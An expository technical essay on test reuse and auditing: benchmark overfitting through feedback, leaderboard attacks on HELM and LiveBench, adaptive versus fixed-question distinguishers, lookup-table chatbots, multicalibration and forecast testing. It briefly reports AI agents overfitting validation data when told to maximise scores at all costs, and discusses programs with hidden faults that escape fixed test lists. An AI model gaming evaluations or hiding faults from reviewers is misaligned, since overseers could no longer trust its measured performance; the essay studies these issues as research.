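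Prompts of 32 tokens largely reproduced the original performance. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, even though the first agent had made about 30 non-standard choices, but performance dropped sharply at 8. The researchers also ran the search with one bit of feedback per submission, so the agent learned only whether it had beaten its best model so far. The agent did as well as with full scores, or better. With this one-bit feedback, 5,000 validation cases, and at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the description-length bound gives a margin of 4.7 points for the seventh improvement and smaller margins for the earlier ones.

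The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on separate holdout data. The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. Whether the agents overfit therefore depended on what they were trying to do and what they could see, and the same is presumably true of people.

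#### Many scores at once

People usually compare language models on several criteria, such as mathematics, coding, safety and cost, and different weightings of these criteria produce different winners. Allouah and Duchi show that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because a submission that doesn't improve overall may still be the best under some weighting. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required number of test cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the required number of test cases grows as √k, so n test cases again support only on the order of n² submissions.

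They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Every submission was a router that sent each prompt to one of two language models, chosen at random. The attacker used the feedback once, to combine the routers by majority vote, and compared the combined router's score on the reused test cases with its score on cases held back. With "scalar" feedback, the attacker learned only of new records for the overall score. With "Pareto" feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each task whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

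| Benchmark | Score gap, scalar (points) | Score gap, Pareto (points) | False winners, scalar | False winners, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

The score gap is the 90th percentile over repeated trials. A false winner is an attack that came first on the reused cases but not on the held-back ones. On HELM Lite, the richer feedback raised the share of trials with a false winner from almost none to almost all.

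These attacks took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. No human reviewer asks that many questions, although a team of automated agents could. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The evidence so far suggests that people who respond to clear differences in one score seldom reach the limit. It is much less informative about people who look through many scores for anything unusual, as reviewers searching for faults usually do.

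#### Leaked test items

A benchmark score can also be too high because the test items were in the model's training data. People often call this leakage overfitting as well, but it can inflate even the first score, whereas overfitting through feedback builds up over many submissions. Overfitting through feedback can also happen when the developer never sees a test item, as Allouah and Duchi stress, so keeping the items secret prevents only leakage. Noisy or infrequent feedback limits what developers can learn from the scores, but it doesn't stop a model from using answers it has already memorised.

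New test cases help with both problems, but a lower score on them could come from either problem or from the new cases being harder. The number of earlier submissions is a useful clue, since a model scored only once or twice can't have learned much from feedback.

The two problems can also overlap when the questioners are language models. The bound that Bertran and colleagues use assumes that the fresh agent knows nothing about the validation cases except what the short prompt contains. That may not be quite true for a public data set such as CIFAR-10, because the model behind the agent was probably trained on years of published results showing which methods score well on it.

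## Can a system pass every fixed list of questions and fail a conversation?

Reusing checked cases causes errors because the cases are only a sample. Now suppose the reviewer doesn't depend on a sample. The system answers every question exactly, she recognises every faulty answer, and she can ask as many questions as she has time for. Whether she finds a fault can still depend entirely on whether she may use earlier answers to choose later questions.

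Suppose the hospital numbers its files from 0 to 1,048,575, so each number takes 20 bits. Whoever installs the survival program draws one of these numbers at random, and the program reports it as its version number to anyone who asks. The program works properly on every file except the one with that number, for which it outputs 100 percent whatever the file contains. A reviewer who asks for the version number and then enters the file with the same number finds the fault in two questions. If she has to write down all her questions before asking any, she can only guess which file to include. A list of 1,000 files contains the right one with probability 1,000/1,048,576, or just under 0.1 percent.

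A long enough list can still replace her follow-up, as it can for any fixed function, but it has to contain all 1,048,576 files. Longer version numbers soon make such a list impossible to work through. With 128 bits, the follow-up would still take two questions, while a list checked at a billion files per second since the Big Bang would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including the faulty file.

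The example depends on the random draw. For any one installed copy, a fixed list of two questions exposes it, such as "what is your version number?" followed by file 731,204. In general, if a program is a fixed function, the questions from any conversation that exposes it also work as a fixed list, so no such program passes every fixed list and fails a conversation. But a program can be almost certain to pass any list whose author doesn't know the secret number, and a reviewer looking for an unknown fault is in that position.

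### Two kinds of distinguisher

Cryptographers study this difference with pseudorandom functions. People who share a secret key use these functions to encrypt and authenticate messages. A pseudorandom function F gives one answer to each question, which depends on a random key k. Its answers should look like those of a truly random function R, whose answer to each possible question is drawn separately at random. F is pseudorandom if every efficient distinguisher that questions either F or R, without knowing which, has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. The standard definition allows the distinguisher to be adaptive, but in *Composition Does Not Imply Adaptive Security* (2005), Pietrzak also considers functions that only have to withstand non-adaptive distinguishers.

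Changing a single answer can make a function fail adaptive questioning while it still passes every fixed list. Suppose a function meets the standard definition and answers question 0 with a, and we then make it answer question a with 0. If there are N possible answers, a fixed list of q questions includes question a with probability about q/N, which is negligible for large N. An adaptive distinguisher finds the changed answer by asking question 0 and then asking question a.

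Follow-ups can also expose a function that has no special question. Berman, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *Hardness-Preserving Reductions via Cuckoo Hashing*, give the example of a random involution, which essentially pairs up the possible questions and answers each with its partner. An adaptive distinguisher asks any question x, receives y, and then asks y. If the answer is x, the function is almost certainly an involution. With a million possible questions, a fixed list of 100 has only about a 0.5 percent chance of containing a pair, and without one the answers look almost exactly like random ones. A reviewer does something similar when she gives a translation program its own output and checks whether the original sentence comes back.

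### Combining two functions

If a function withstands only questions fixed in advance, its designer might try to protect it by combining it with another function. One way is to put each question to both functions, add the two answers, and keep the remainder after dividing by N. The result looks random if either answer does. Another way is sequential composition, which feeds one function's output into the other.

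Maurer and Pietrzak (2004), in *Composition of Random Systems*, studied distinguishers with unlimited computing power but a limited number of questions. Suppose that q fixed questions give no such distinguisher an advantage above ε over either function. Then q adaptive questions give none an advantage above

2ε(1 + ln(1/ε))

over the combination, in the form in which Pietrzak states the theorem. For sequential composition, both functions must be permutations, meaning that no two questions have the same answer. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 5.605, or about 0.11. Maurer, Pietrzak and Renner later reduced it to the sum of the two non-adaptive advantages, which is 0.02 here.

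The example with question a shows why combining can help. Suppose two such functions have secret 20-bit numbers a and b. When the distinguisher asks question 0, it now receives the remainder of a + b, which reveals neither number. Even if it asks question a, the second function's random answer hides the first function's 0. For 1,000 fixed questions, ε is below 0.001 for each function, so a distinguisher that asks the combination 1,000 adaptive questions has an advantage of at most 0.002.

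Many cryptographers expected something similar to hold for distinguishers with limited computing power, and Pietrzak writes that he shared this belief "until recently". Myers, in *Black-Box Composition Does Not Imply Adaptive Security* (2004), attributes much of the apparent security of widely used ciphers such as DES and AES to their repeated use of a scrambling step.

### Three questions that break a combination

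Pietrzak showed that this belief is false if the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption holds. The assumption concerns a group with a generator g, such as certain numbers multiplied modulo a large prime. It states that no efficient procedure can distinguish the triple g^x, g^y, g^(xy), for random x and y, from three random members of the group.

He constructed two functions, F and G, that look random to any efficient non-adaptive distinguisher. Each contains its own keys for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the private key can decrypt it. The combination multiplies their answers. An adaptive distinguisher breaks it as follows:

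1. It sends a particular opening question. Each function outputs its public key, and the distinguisher receives the product of the two keys.
2. It sends this product back. Each function divides the product by its own public key, which leaves the other function's key, and uses that key to encrypt a fixed message. The distinguisher receives the product of the two encrypted messages.
3. It sends back both products. Each function recomputes the encrypted message that it produced in step 2, divides it out, and decrypts what is left with its private key. If the result is the fixed message, the function outputs its whole secret key.

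After three answers, the distinguisher has both secret keys and can predict every later answer. It could not have written the third question in advance, because that question must contain messages encrypted with keys that appear only during the exchange. If the group has P members, a question on a fixed list passes the check in step 3 with probability at most 2/P. For a million fixed questions and a group of about 2^128 members, the chance that any of them passes is below 10^−32. The other answers look random unless someone can break the Diffie-Hellman assumption or the ordinary pseudorandom function that F and G use internally.

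This doesn't contradict Maurer and Pietrzak's theorem. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and recognise F or G from a fixed list, so these functions don't meet the theorem's condition. Pietrzak also gives a pair of functions whose sequential composition reveals both keys after three adaptive questions.

Myers had already found an obstacle to proving that composition works. He describes an imaginary world in which everyone can consult two extra devices. The first holds a large collection of random permutations. The second helps to recognise compositions of them, but only in stages. It issues a batch of random questions for the function under test and, after receiving the answers, issues two more. If all the answers fit some composition of permutations from the collection, it predicts a further answer, and otherwise it rejects.

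An adaptive attacker only has to relay questions and answers between the helper and the function under test. A non-adaptive attacker may consult the devices as often as it likes but can send the function only one batch of questions, so it can answer the helper's first batch but not the two questions that follow. When these devices are available, there are permutations that withstand every efficient non-adaptive attacker but whose composition doesn't withstand adaptive ones. Most proofs in cryptography would remain valid if everyone had access to such devices, so no proof of that kind can show that composing non-adaptively secure permutations always protects against adaptive attackers.

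#### What a counterexample must contain

Pietrzak's functions need public-key encryption, although pseudorandom functions use only a shared secret key. In *Composition Implies Adaptive Security in Minicrypt*, Pietrzak (2006) proved that any such example must involve public-key cryptography. Suppose F and G withstand fixed questions, but an efficient distinguisher D recognises their composition G(F(x)) from two adaptive questions. Then two people who share no secret can use D to agree on one without an eavesdropper learning it.

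Amélie picks a secret bit and a key for F, and Benoît picks a key for G. They both run D to find its first question. If Amélie's bit is 0, she sends Benoît F's answer, and if it is 1, she sends a random string. Benoît puts what he receives through G and sends back the result, which determines D's second question. Amélie again sends F's answer or a random string, depending on her bit. Benoît puts this through G too, but doesn't send back the result. He now has two answers that come from the composition only if Amélie's bit was 0, so he can use D to guess the bit better than chance.

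The eavesdropper doesn't have Benoît's last result. The one output of G that she saw looks random, so D's second question helps her no more than a question from a fixed list would, and F is secure against fixed lists. She therefore can't distinguish F's answers from random strings. Amélie and Benoît can agree on a whole key by repeating the procedure.

So two strangers can always use a pair of functions whose composition fails in this way to agree on a secret in public. Pietrzak extends the result to any number of rounds. Either composing two functions that withstand k − 1 rounds of questions always gives one that withstands k rounds, or this kind of key agreement is possible in 2k − 1 messages. The result offers some reassurance about compositions but none about a single function, because a single function can have a secret version number without encryption.

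These are all existence results. They show that passing a fixed list of questions, however long, does not by itself imply that a system will pass in conversation. They do not show that AI systems behave this way. The functions fail in conversation because someone designed them to, and the proofs contain no evidence on whether training could produce anything similar.

### When fixed questions are enough

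Suppose the survival program no longer reports its version number, but still mishandles one randomly chosen file. The reviewer now learns from each correct answer only that this file isn't the faulty one. Whether she chooses 1,000 files beforehand or as she goes, her chance of finding the fault is just under 0.1 percent. Follow-ups helped her before only because a harmless answer revealed where to look.

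Berman and colleagues state a general condition under which security against fixed questions implies security against adaptive ones. Split the function's secret key into two parts, u and v, and for each u declare certain lists of questions "bad". The condition has three requirements:

- For any fixed list of at most q questions, a random u makes the list bad with probability at most ε.
- If a list isn't bad for u, then a random v makes the answers to it completely random.
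- Adding questions to a bad list never makes it good again.

Any adaptive distinguisher with q questions then has an advantage of at most ε, whatever its computing power.

To see why, suppose the distinguisher questions a truly random function, and u is drawn only after it has finished. Its questions can't depend on u, so they form a bad list with probability at most ε, just as a fixed list would. If the list isn't bad, the third requirement guarantees that it wasn't bad at any earlier stage. At every stage, the real function would therefore have given answers with the same probabilities as the random one, so the two cases can differ only when the list is bad.

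In a random function with one changed answer, u is the number of the question whose answer was changed, and a list is bad if it contains question u. The condition holds as long as no other answer depends on u. It fails if the answer to question 0 is u, because that answer is then not random once u is fixed.

Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026), in *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH*, call functions that meet the condition almost-random. They also reduce the risk by combining the answers of m independent copies with exclusive or. The list is then bad for the combined function only if it is bad for every copy, so ε falls to ε^m. A function with ε = 1/2 is useless on its own, but combining 20 copies lowers the bound to about one in a million.

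#### Restricting the questions

Berman and Haitner (2012), in *From Non-Adaptive to Adaptive Pseudorandom Functions*, found a simple way to take a function F that withstands only fixed questions and make it safe against follow-ups. They draw a random hash function h that maps every possible question to one of T questions, keep h secret as part of the key, and answer question x with F(h(x)). This construction calls F once per question, while earlier general constructions called it about n times for an n-bit question.

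The proof first replaces F with a truly random function. If an adaptive distinguisher could tell the two apart behind the hash, a non-adaptive one could also tell them apart by asking all T questions in advance, drawing its own hash h, and using the stored answers to simulate the whole conversation. That is impossible if F withstands every fixed list of T questions.

After the replacement, the only remaining flaw is that h may send two different questions to the same place and so give them the same answer. Until the questioner asks such a pair, the answers are random and reveal nothing about h except that the questions so far went to different places, so follow-ups don't help to find a pair. The probability of finding one with s questions is at most s²/T, which is below one in a million for 1,000 adaptive questions and T = 2^40.

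The s² makes the guarantee much weaker than the one for fixed questions. Suppose no non-adaptive distinguisher running in time up to 2^60 has an advantage above 2^−60 against F. Then, ignoring smaller factors, the hashed function has the corresponding adaptive guarantee only up to about 2^19. Berman and colleagues later raised this to about 2^58 by using two hash functions and two calls to F, then adding a third hash of the question to the result.

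Hashing also removes almost every hidden special question. If the secret number has 128 bits, the probability that the corresponding question is among the 2^40 that h can reach is only 2^−88. But this works because a pseudorandom function only has to look random, so it doesn't matter which of the T questions it answers. A survival program that replaced each patient's file with another one at random would be useless. The hospital could instead limit each file to, for instance, ten yes-or-no entries, so that a fixed list could cover every possible file.

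### A stored reply for every conversation

Unlike the functions discussed so far, a chatbot has to take the earlier conversation into account. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does this in the crudest possible way. He was discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether the partner is a machine.

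Block imagines that programmers write down a sensible reply for every conversation that could take place within a limited time, such as an hour. A machine then looks up the conversation so far and outputs the stored reply. It passes every test of that length, with or without follow-up questions. Block argues that the machine still has no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on what they are.

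The difficulty is the size of the table. Suppose the judge asks 20 questions and picks each from a menu of 1,000. The machine always gives the same reply after the same series of questions, so the table needs one entry for each possible series. There are 1,000 possible first questions, a million possible pairs, and 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible series of 20. The shorter series add only about 0.1 percent. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so the table would need about ten billion entries for every atom.

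A much smaller table can pass a weaker test. If the judge asks each question in a new session, 1,000 entries cover the whole menu. If the programmers know the list of 20 questions and their order, they need only 20 entries. Such a table passes a published list but fails as soon as the judge asks about one of its earlier replies.

Stuart Shieber answered Block in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a claim by asking a series of unpredictable questions, and a false claim has only a small chance of passing. If the Turing test works the same way, the judge can very probably rule out a lookup table without showing that one is logically impossible. A table of any physically possible size can hold only a tiny fraction of all long conversations, so a machine that keeps replying sensibly almost certainly generates its replies by some more compact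 method.

In the example, a table with 10^15 entries can cover nearly every conversation of up to five questions. But there are 10^18 series of six questions, so if the judge chooses questions at random, the table will have no entry for the conversation by the sixth question at least 99.9 percent of the time. A language model with a trillion parameters is also far too small to store a separate reply for every conversation of 20 questions.

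The judge doesn't need follow-up questions for this argument. She could draw all 20 questions at random the day before, as long as the programmers don't find out and the machine has to answer each one before seeing the next. The table fails because nobody can predict her questions. Unpredictable questions don't help in the same way against the survival program with the secret version number. That fault takes only 20 bits to store, and 1,000 random files miss it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

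## What does it cost to build a predictor that withstands follow-up queries?

The developers of the survival program want its predictions to hold up even if the reviewer can query it about any patient she likes. This requires a larger program and more checked cases to build it. How much larger the program must be depends on what the reviewer may see and ask.

### Four levels of access

In their work on outcome indistinguishability, Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for the medical board that audits the program. At every level, the board receives a patient's file with an outcome that is either real or simulated from the program's prediction. The levels differ in what else it gets:

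- With no access, it sees only the file and the outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for this patient.
- With oracle access, it can enter any other file, real or invented, and see the prediction.
- With code access, it receives the program's full code.

Oracle access lets the board ask follow-up questions about other patients. Suppose the board receives the file of an 81-year-old man who died after the program had given him a 70 percent chance. With sample access, the board can use only the file, the outcome and the program's prediction. With oracle access, it can also enter the same file with the age changed to 61, or with an earlier-stage tumour, even if its records contain no such patient.

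Oracle access adds something only because the board can choose its questions based on the case it has to judge. As explained earlier, a larger set of fixed tests can replace a board that asks all its questions before seeing the case and keeps only short notes.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The two lower levels correspond to properties that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to address fairness between groups of people. Both start from a collection of groups, such as "over 80" or "women with heart disease". A program is multiaccurate if its average prediction in every group is close to the group's actual survival rate. It is multicalibrated if this also holds among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. For example, if it gives some women with heart disease a 70 percent chance of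 survival, about 70 percent of those women must survive.

The no-access level corresponds to multiaccuracy. Each group has a test that outputs yes if the patient is in the group and alive, like the earlier test for patients over 80. Conversely, any test defines two groups: the patients for whom it would output yes if they survived, and those for whom it would output yes if they died. If the program is accurate on average in both groups, the test has little advantage.

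A multiaccurate program can still be badly wrong about individual patients. Suppose every patient has a 50 percent chance of survival, and the program predicts 0 percent for a random half of them and 100 percent for the rest. In any large group chosen without looking at these predictions, the average prediction is close to the true survival rate. But a board with sample access can test for patients who have a prediction of 0 percent and are alive. These make up 25 percent of real cases and none of the simulated ones.

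Sample access corresponds to multicalibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) restates this equivalence in a simple form, in which it is enough to consider tests that use only the prediction, the outcome, and whether the patient belongs to a given group.

The conversion requires a very small ε for small groups. If the smallest group has a share γ of the population and the predictions take m different values, then passing the corresponding tests at ε = α²γ/m guarantees multicalibration with error α. For a group of 10 percent, ten prediction values and an error of 10 points, ε has to be 0.0001. This is because the definition ignores only prediction values that the program gives to less than 1 percent of the group. A slice just above that limit contains 0.1 percent of all patients, so an error of 10 points there gives the test an advantage of about 0.0001.

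Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, study calibrated multiaccuracy, a less demanding property between the two. The program must be multiaccurate and calibrated over the whole population, but it need not be calibrated within each group. This is enough to make its predictions useful for many standard decision problems, and it is little harder to achieve than multiaccuracy. But it misses some errors that a reviewer might care about. Suppose the program predicts 30 percent for half of the old patients and half of the young ones, and 70 percent for everyone else. The actual rates are 20 and 80 percent for the old, and 40 and 60 percent for the young. Every prediction is off by 10 points, but if the age groups are equally large, the errors cancel within each age group and at each prediction value, so the program still satisfies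 calibrated multiaccuracy.

### Audit, correct, repeat

Dwork and colleagues give a construction that works at all four levels:

1. Start with a program that outputs 50 percent for everybody.
2. Audit it by estimating the advantage of every test in the class.
3. If no test has an advantage above ε, stop.
4. Otherwise pick a test that does, and shift the predictions in the direction that reduces its advantage. Then go back to step 2.

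The correction adds (Δ/2)·d to each patient's prediction. Here Δ is the probability that the test outputs yes on a real case minus the probability that it outputs yes on a simulated one. For each patient, d is 1 if the test outputs yes only when the patient survived, −1 if it outputs yes only when the patient died, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. Any result below 0 percent becomes 0, and any result above 100 percent becomes 100.

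In the earlier example, the program's predictions for patients over 80, a tenth of the population, are on average 15 points too high. The test "over 80 and alive" therefore has a Δ of −1.5 percentage points. At ε = 0.01 the program fails the test, so the correction lowers the prediction for everyone over 80 by 0.75 points and leaves the other predictions unchanged. If no other test interferes, eight such corrections bring the group's average error just below 10 points, where this test no longer detects it.

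The process has to end, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the truth. To prove this, Dwork and colleagues use the average squared difference between each patient's prediction and his true probability of survival. A correction reduces this quantity by at least

Δ² − Δ²/4 = (3/4)·Δ².

The Δ² term is the gain from moving in the right direction, and the Δ²/4 term is the most that overshooting can subtract from that gain. The quantity can't fall below zero, and it starts at 0.25 or less because a prediction of 50 percent is never off by more than 50 points. The number of corrections is therefore at most 0.25/(0.75·ε²), or 1/(3ε²). That is 33 for ε = 0.1, about 3,300 for ε = 0.01, and 33 million for the ε of 0.0001 in the multicalibration example. The developers don't have to know the true probabilities, which appear only in the proof.

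Dwork and colleagues build the predictor in rounds, and the tests with oracle access query the current version in each round. This keeps the construction from being circular, since the tests don't need the finished program. The true probabilities would pass any such test, so a test that the current version fails still shows which way to correct it.

A reviewer may also follow up with information that the files lack, such as a new scan. The developers can then add the scan to the files, allow tests that use it, and continue correcting the current program. Dwork and colleagues argue that this can't go on forever either, because any addition that significantly helps the tests also forces corrections that bring the program closer to the truth.

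The bound limits the number of rounds but not the time each round takes. If the developers try every test, each audit takes time proportional to the number of tests in the class. For rich classes there may be no much faster method, because finding a test that the program fails is as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding the best rule in a class when none is perfect.

### One set of checked cases for all the rounds

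The developers are the analysts here, because they used the checked cases to correct the program in round one, so the program they audit in round two depends on those cases. If they use new cases in every round, each round takes on the order of log|A|/ε² cases for |A| tests, and all the rounds together take about log|A|/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, the total is about 10,000 log|A| cases, and each five-year outcome takes five years to collect.

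Counting bits doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. Each correction reveals which of the |A| tests the program failed, so 1/ε² corrections can reveal about log|A|/ε² bits. With that many bits, the description-length bound again requires log|A|/ε⁴ cases.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use differential privacy instead. Their algorithm accesses the checked cases only through "guess-and-check" queries. In each query, it submits a group and a guess of that group's average outcome, and a differentially private procedure either accepts the guess or returns a better figure. Because the procedure is private, the results on adaptive data analysis apply, and the developers can use the same sample in every round. The method suits this problem because the number of corrections is limited, by the potential argument, and accepting a guess reveals very little about the sample.

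With added noise, n cases can answer about n²τ⁴ adaptive questions at tolerance τ. For 1/ε² rounds at tolerance ε, this rule suggests that the developers need on the order of 1/ε³ cases instead of 1/ε⁴. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) gets the same dependence on ε in a different application. Its mechanism searches the same data for violations in every round, instead of using separate subsets. It picks a violation at random, favouring large ones, so that its choice depends little on any single case.

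Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show that even fewer cases are enough, about log|A|/ε² for any finite class A of sample-access tests, ignoring smaller factors. Estimating every test once for a program fixed beforehand takes the same order of cases, so the rounds of correction add almost nothing to the number needed. Their algorithm processes the cases in sequence. It commits to a prediction for each patient before it sees the outcome, and only then updates, so no outcome can influence the prediction it is used to check.

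Earlier methods of this kind produced a randomized program, so a reviewer who enters the same file twice may get two different numbers. Noarov and Roth point out that this complicates auditing and that two identical people can receive different predictions. The developers can't always solve this by making the random choices once and keeping the results, because the program may lose its calibration. Suppose a program predicts the chance of survival for two equally common kinds of patient, one that always dies and one that always survives. For those who die, it outputs one-third with probability 2/3 and two-thirds otherwise. For those who survive, it does the reverse. The program is perfectly calibrated, since one-third of the patients given a prediction of one-third survive, as do two-thirds of those given two-thirds. But if the developers fix one of these two numbers for each kind of patient,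 the calibration error is at least one-sixth.

If every file is rare, fixing the coin flips does no harm, because the errors average out. If a file is very common, the developers can measure its survival rate directly. For files in between, Noarov and Roth restrict the random predictions to a range around the observed rate, which narrows as the file becomes more common, and then fix the coin flips. For full multicalibration, their deterministic program needs about 1/ε³ cases, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for the best earlier one. At ε = 0.1, that means a thousand cases instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. These results are for sample access, so they don't make it easier to withstand questions about other patients.

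### How large the program gets

Dwork and colleagues measure size as the number of logic gates in a circuit. Suppose every test has at most s gates. To compute a correction, the new program needs two copies of the test, one with the outcome set to "alive" and one with it set to "dead". A sample-access test also uses the current prediction for the patient, which the circuit has already computed and can feed to both copies. Each round therefore adds at most 3s gates, including the arithmetic, and the final size is on the order of s/ε².

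A test with oracle access may also need predictions for q other patients. The circuit hasn't computed these, so each query requires a full copy of the current program. The two copies of the test together use 2q copies of the program, and the patient's own prediction uses one more. Each round therefore multiplies the size by about 2q + 1, and the bound becomes s·q^(O(1/ε²)).

The table compares the bounds for s = 1,000, q = 2 and ε = 0.1, with all unspecified constants set to one.

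| Access | Bound on size | Gates in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None or sample | s/ε² | 10^5 |
| Oracle, q queries | s·q^(1/ε²) | about 10^33 |
| Code, for tests of polynomial size | s^(2^(1/ε²)) | a number with about 4 × 10^30 digits |

Constants make a large difference when they are in an exponent. If we use the limit of 33 rounds and multiply by 5 in each, the oracle-access program has about 2 × 10^26 gates instead of 10^33, but nobody could build a program of either size. By the same count, the sample-access program still has about 100,000 gates. A looser ε greatly reduces the size of the oracle-access program. At ε = 0.2, the formula in the table gives about 3 × 10^10 gates.

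Code access requires such a large program because the tests can grow along with it. A larger program gives the tests more code to analyse, and the next correction has to include the larger test. If the tests can examine only a little of the code, the program's size stays moderate. For tests whose size grows roughly as the square root of the code's length, the bound is s/ε⁴, or 10^7 gates in the example.

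None of these bounds depends on how complicated the real process is. Even if survival depended on something no computer could simulate, a program within these limits would pass every test in the class.

### Checking hard answers with easier ones

Dwork and colleagues show that a small program can't always withstand follow-up queries if a common belief about counting is correct. In that case, the huge bound for oracle access isn't due only to a wasteful construction.

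In a network of n people, a k-clique is a set of k people who all know one another. The known methods for counting k-cliques take time proportional to n raised to a power proportional to k, and researchers generally believe that no method does much better. Dwork and colleagues construct a population in which each case consists of a network, a number k, and a selection of binary digits from the network's k-clique count. The outcome, which has to be yes or no, is yes if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. A questioner can recover the whole count from a few predictions by changing which digits are selected.

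A test can count small cliques itself. For larger ones, it uses the program's answers about cliques one size smaller. Suppose it has to check an answer for k = 4. A 4-clique that includes Anna consists of Anna and three of her acquaintances who all know one another. So for each person, the test enters the network of that person's acquaintances into the program and gets back the number of 3-cliques. The sum of these numbers counts each 4-clique four times, once for each member, so the test divides it by 4. For example, if five people all know one another, each has four acquaintances, who form four 3-cliques. The sum is 20, and dividing by 4 gives the correct count of five 4-cliques.

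A program that passes the test for k = 3 must be right about most 3-cliques. Its answers are then good enough to check its predictions about 4-cliques, so it must be right about most of those too, and so on up to the largest k. A program that passes every test must therefore solve a very hard counting problem, although none of the tests could solve it without the program's answers.

Being right about most networks isn't enough for this argument, because a test that enters n networks would probably get some wrong answers. The tests therefore replace each question with questions about several random networks, and the original answer can be computed from the answers to these. They repeat this a few times and take the majority answer. In the proof, it is enough that the program is right about 94 percent of random networks for each k.

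Suppose the networks have n = 100 people and the largest cliques have 30 members. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each test takes n³ steps, or a million. If the fastest known methods of counting cliques can't be improved, a program that passes all 30 tests at ε = 1/3,000 needs at least n^20 steps, or 10^40. For sample-access tests of a million gates, a program with about 10^13 gates is enough at the same ε.

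The upper and lower bounds don't match. For tests of polynomial size, the exponent in the construction grows as 1/ε², but the exponent in the lower bound grows only as 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues also prove a hardness result under a weaker assumption, but it applies only when ε shrinks as the cases get larger.

They use the separation to support a political demand that auditors should at least be able to query risk programs, such as those used in courts. The theorem does show that a board that can query a program can detect faults that a board with the same computing power would miss if it had only past predictions. But the population is artificial, and the proof gives no reason to think that patients' outcomes build on one another as clique counts do. Also, if no program of feasible size can pass an oracle-access test, failing it doesn't show that the developers could have done better.

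### Do the queries have to be adaptive?

Dwork and colleagues attribute the power of oracle access to adaptive queries, by which they mean queries that depend on the sampled patient. These queries need not depend on the program's earlier answers. In the clique test, the sampled network determines all n networks of acquaintances, so the test can list them before it receives any answers. The step that replaces each question with random ones comes from a result by Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum. Dwork and colleagues don't say whether any of those random questions depend on earlier answers, and the rest of their argument doesn't require questions that do.

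The proven gap is therefore between seeing samples and asking questions. The proof doesn't show that the board gains anything by waiting for one answer before it chooses the next question.

The construction also gives the same bound on the program's size whether a test sends all its queries at once or uses each answer to choose the next, as long as the number of queries and the size of the test are the same. Either way, a test with q queries requires q copies of the current program. For example, once the board has the file of the man of 81, it can ask in one batch what the program outputs for the ages 71, 61 and 51, or it can start with 61 and ask about his tumour only if the output barely changes.

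## What happens when the tests depend on past forecasts and outcomes?

The survival program's predictions take five years to check, but some forecasts can be checked within a day. Suppose the hospital has a second program that predicts every evening how likely the intensive care unit is to be full the next day. Each day provides an outcome that nobody has used before, so the reviewer can base her next test on all the past forecasts and outcomes without reusing checked cases, just as she could when she drew a new patient for every question. But the forecasts can also depend on that history, and the developer who decides how the program computes them (the forecaster, from here on) may know how she tests.

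A test now takes the record of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "reject". Dwork and colleagues point out that "pass" is the preferred result of such a test, whereas a distinguisher answers yes or no and neither answer is preferred.

### Passing without knowing anything

Suppose the reviewer compares the average forecast with the share of days on which the unit was full. The forecaster can forecast 0 percent on the first day and then repeat the previous day's outcome, with 100 percent after a full day and 0 percent after any other. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that every outcome except the last cancels when the errors are added up, so after T days the two averages differ by at most 1/T. After 1,000 days the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. If the reviewer announces that she will check each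 weekday separately, he can repeat the outcome from the same weekday a week earlier.

Calibration is more demanding, because the forecasts have to match the observed frequency separately at each forecast value, such as across all the days with a forecast of 30 percent. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities can expect to be calibrated in the long run. A forecaster who only repeats the latest outcome usually isn't calibrated, because full days don't always follow full days.

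A forecaster who knows nothing about what drives the outcomes can still pass. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra constructed a randomised method that is calibrated with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes, as Fortnow and Vohra (2006) describe in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*. The method has to be random because of a counterexample from Dawid. Suppose the unit is full exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Every forecast below 50 percent is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so no deterministic forecaster is calibrated. A randomised forecast avoids this as long as the outcome can't depend on the random draw.

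Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result far beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes it with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then some randomised forecaster passes it with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

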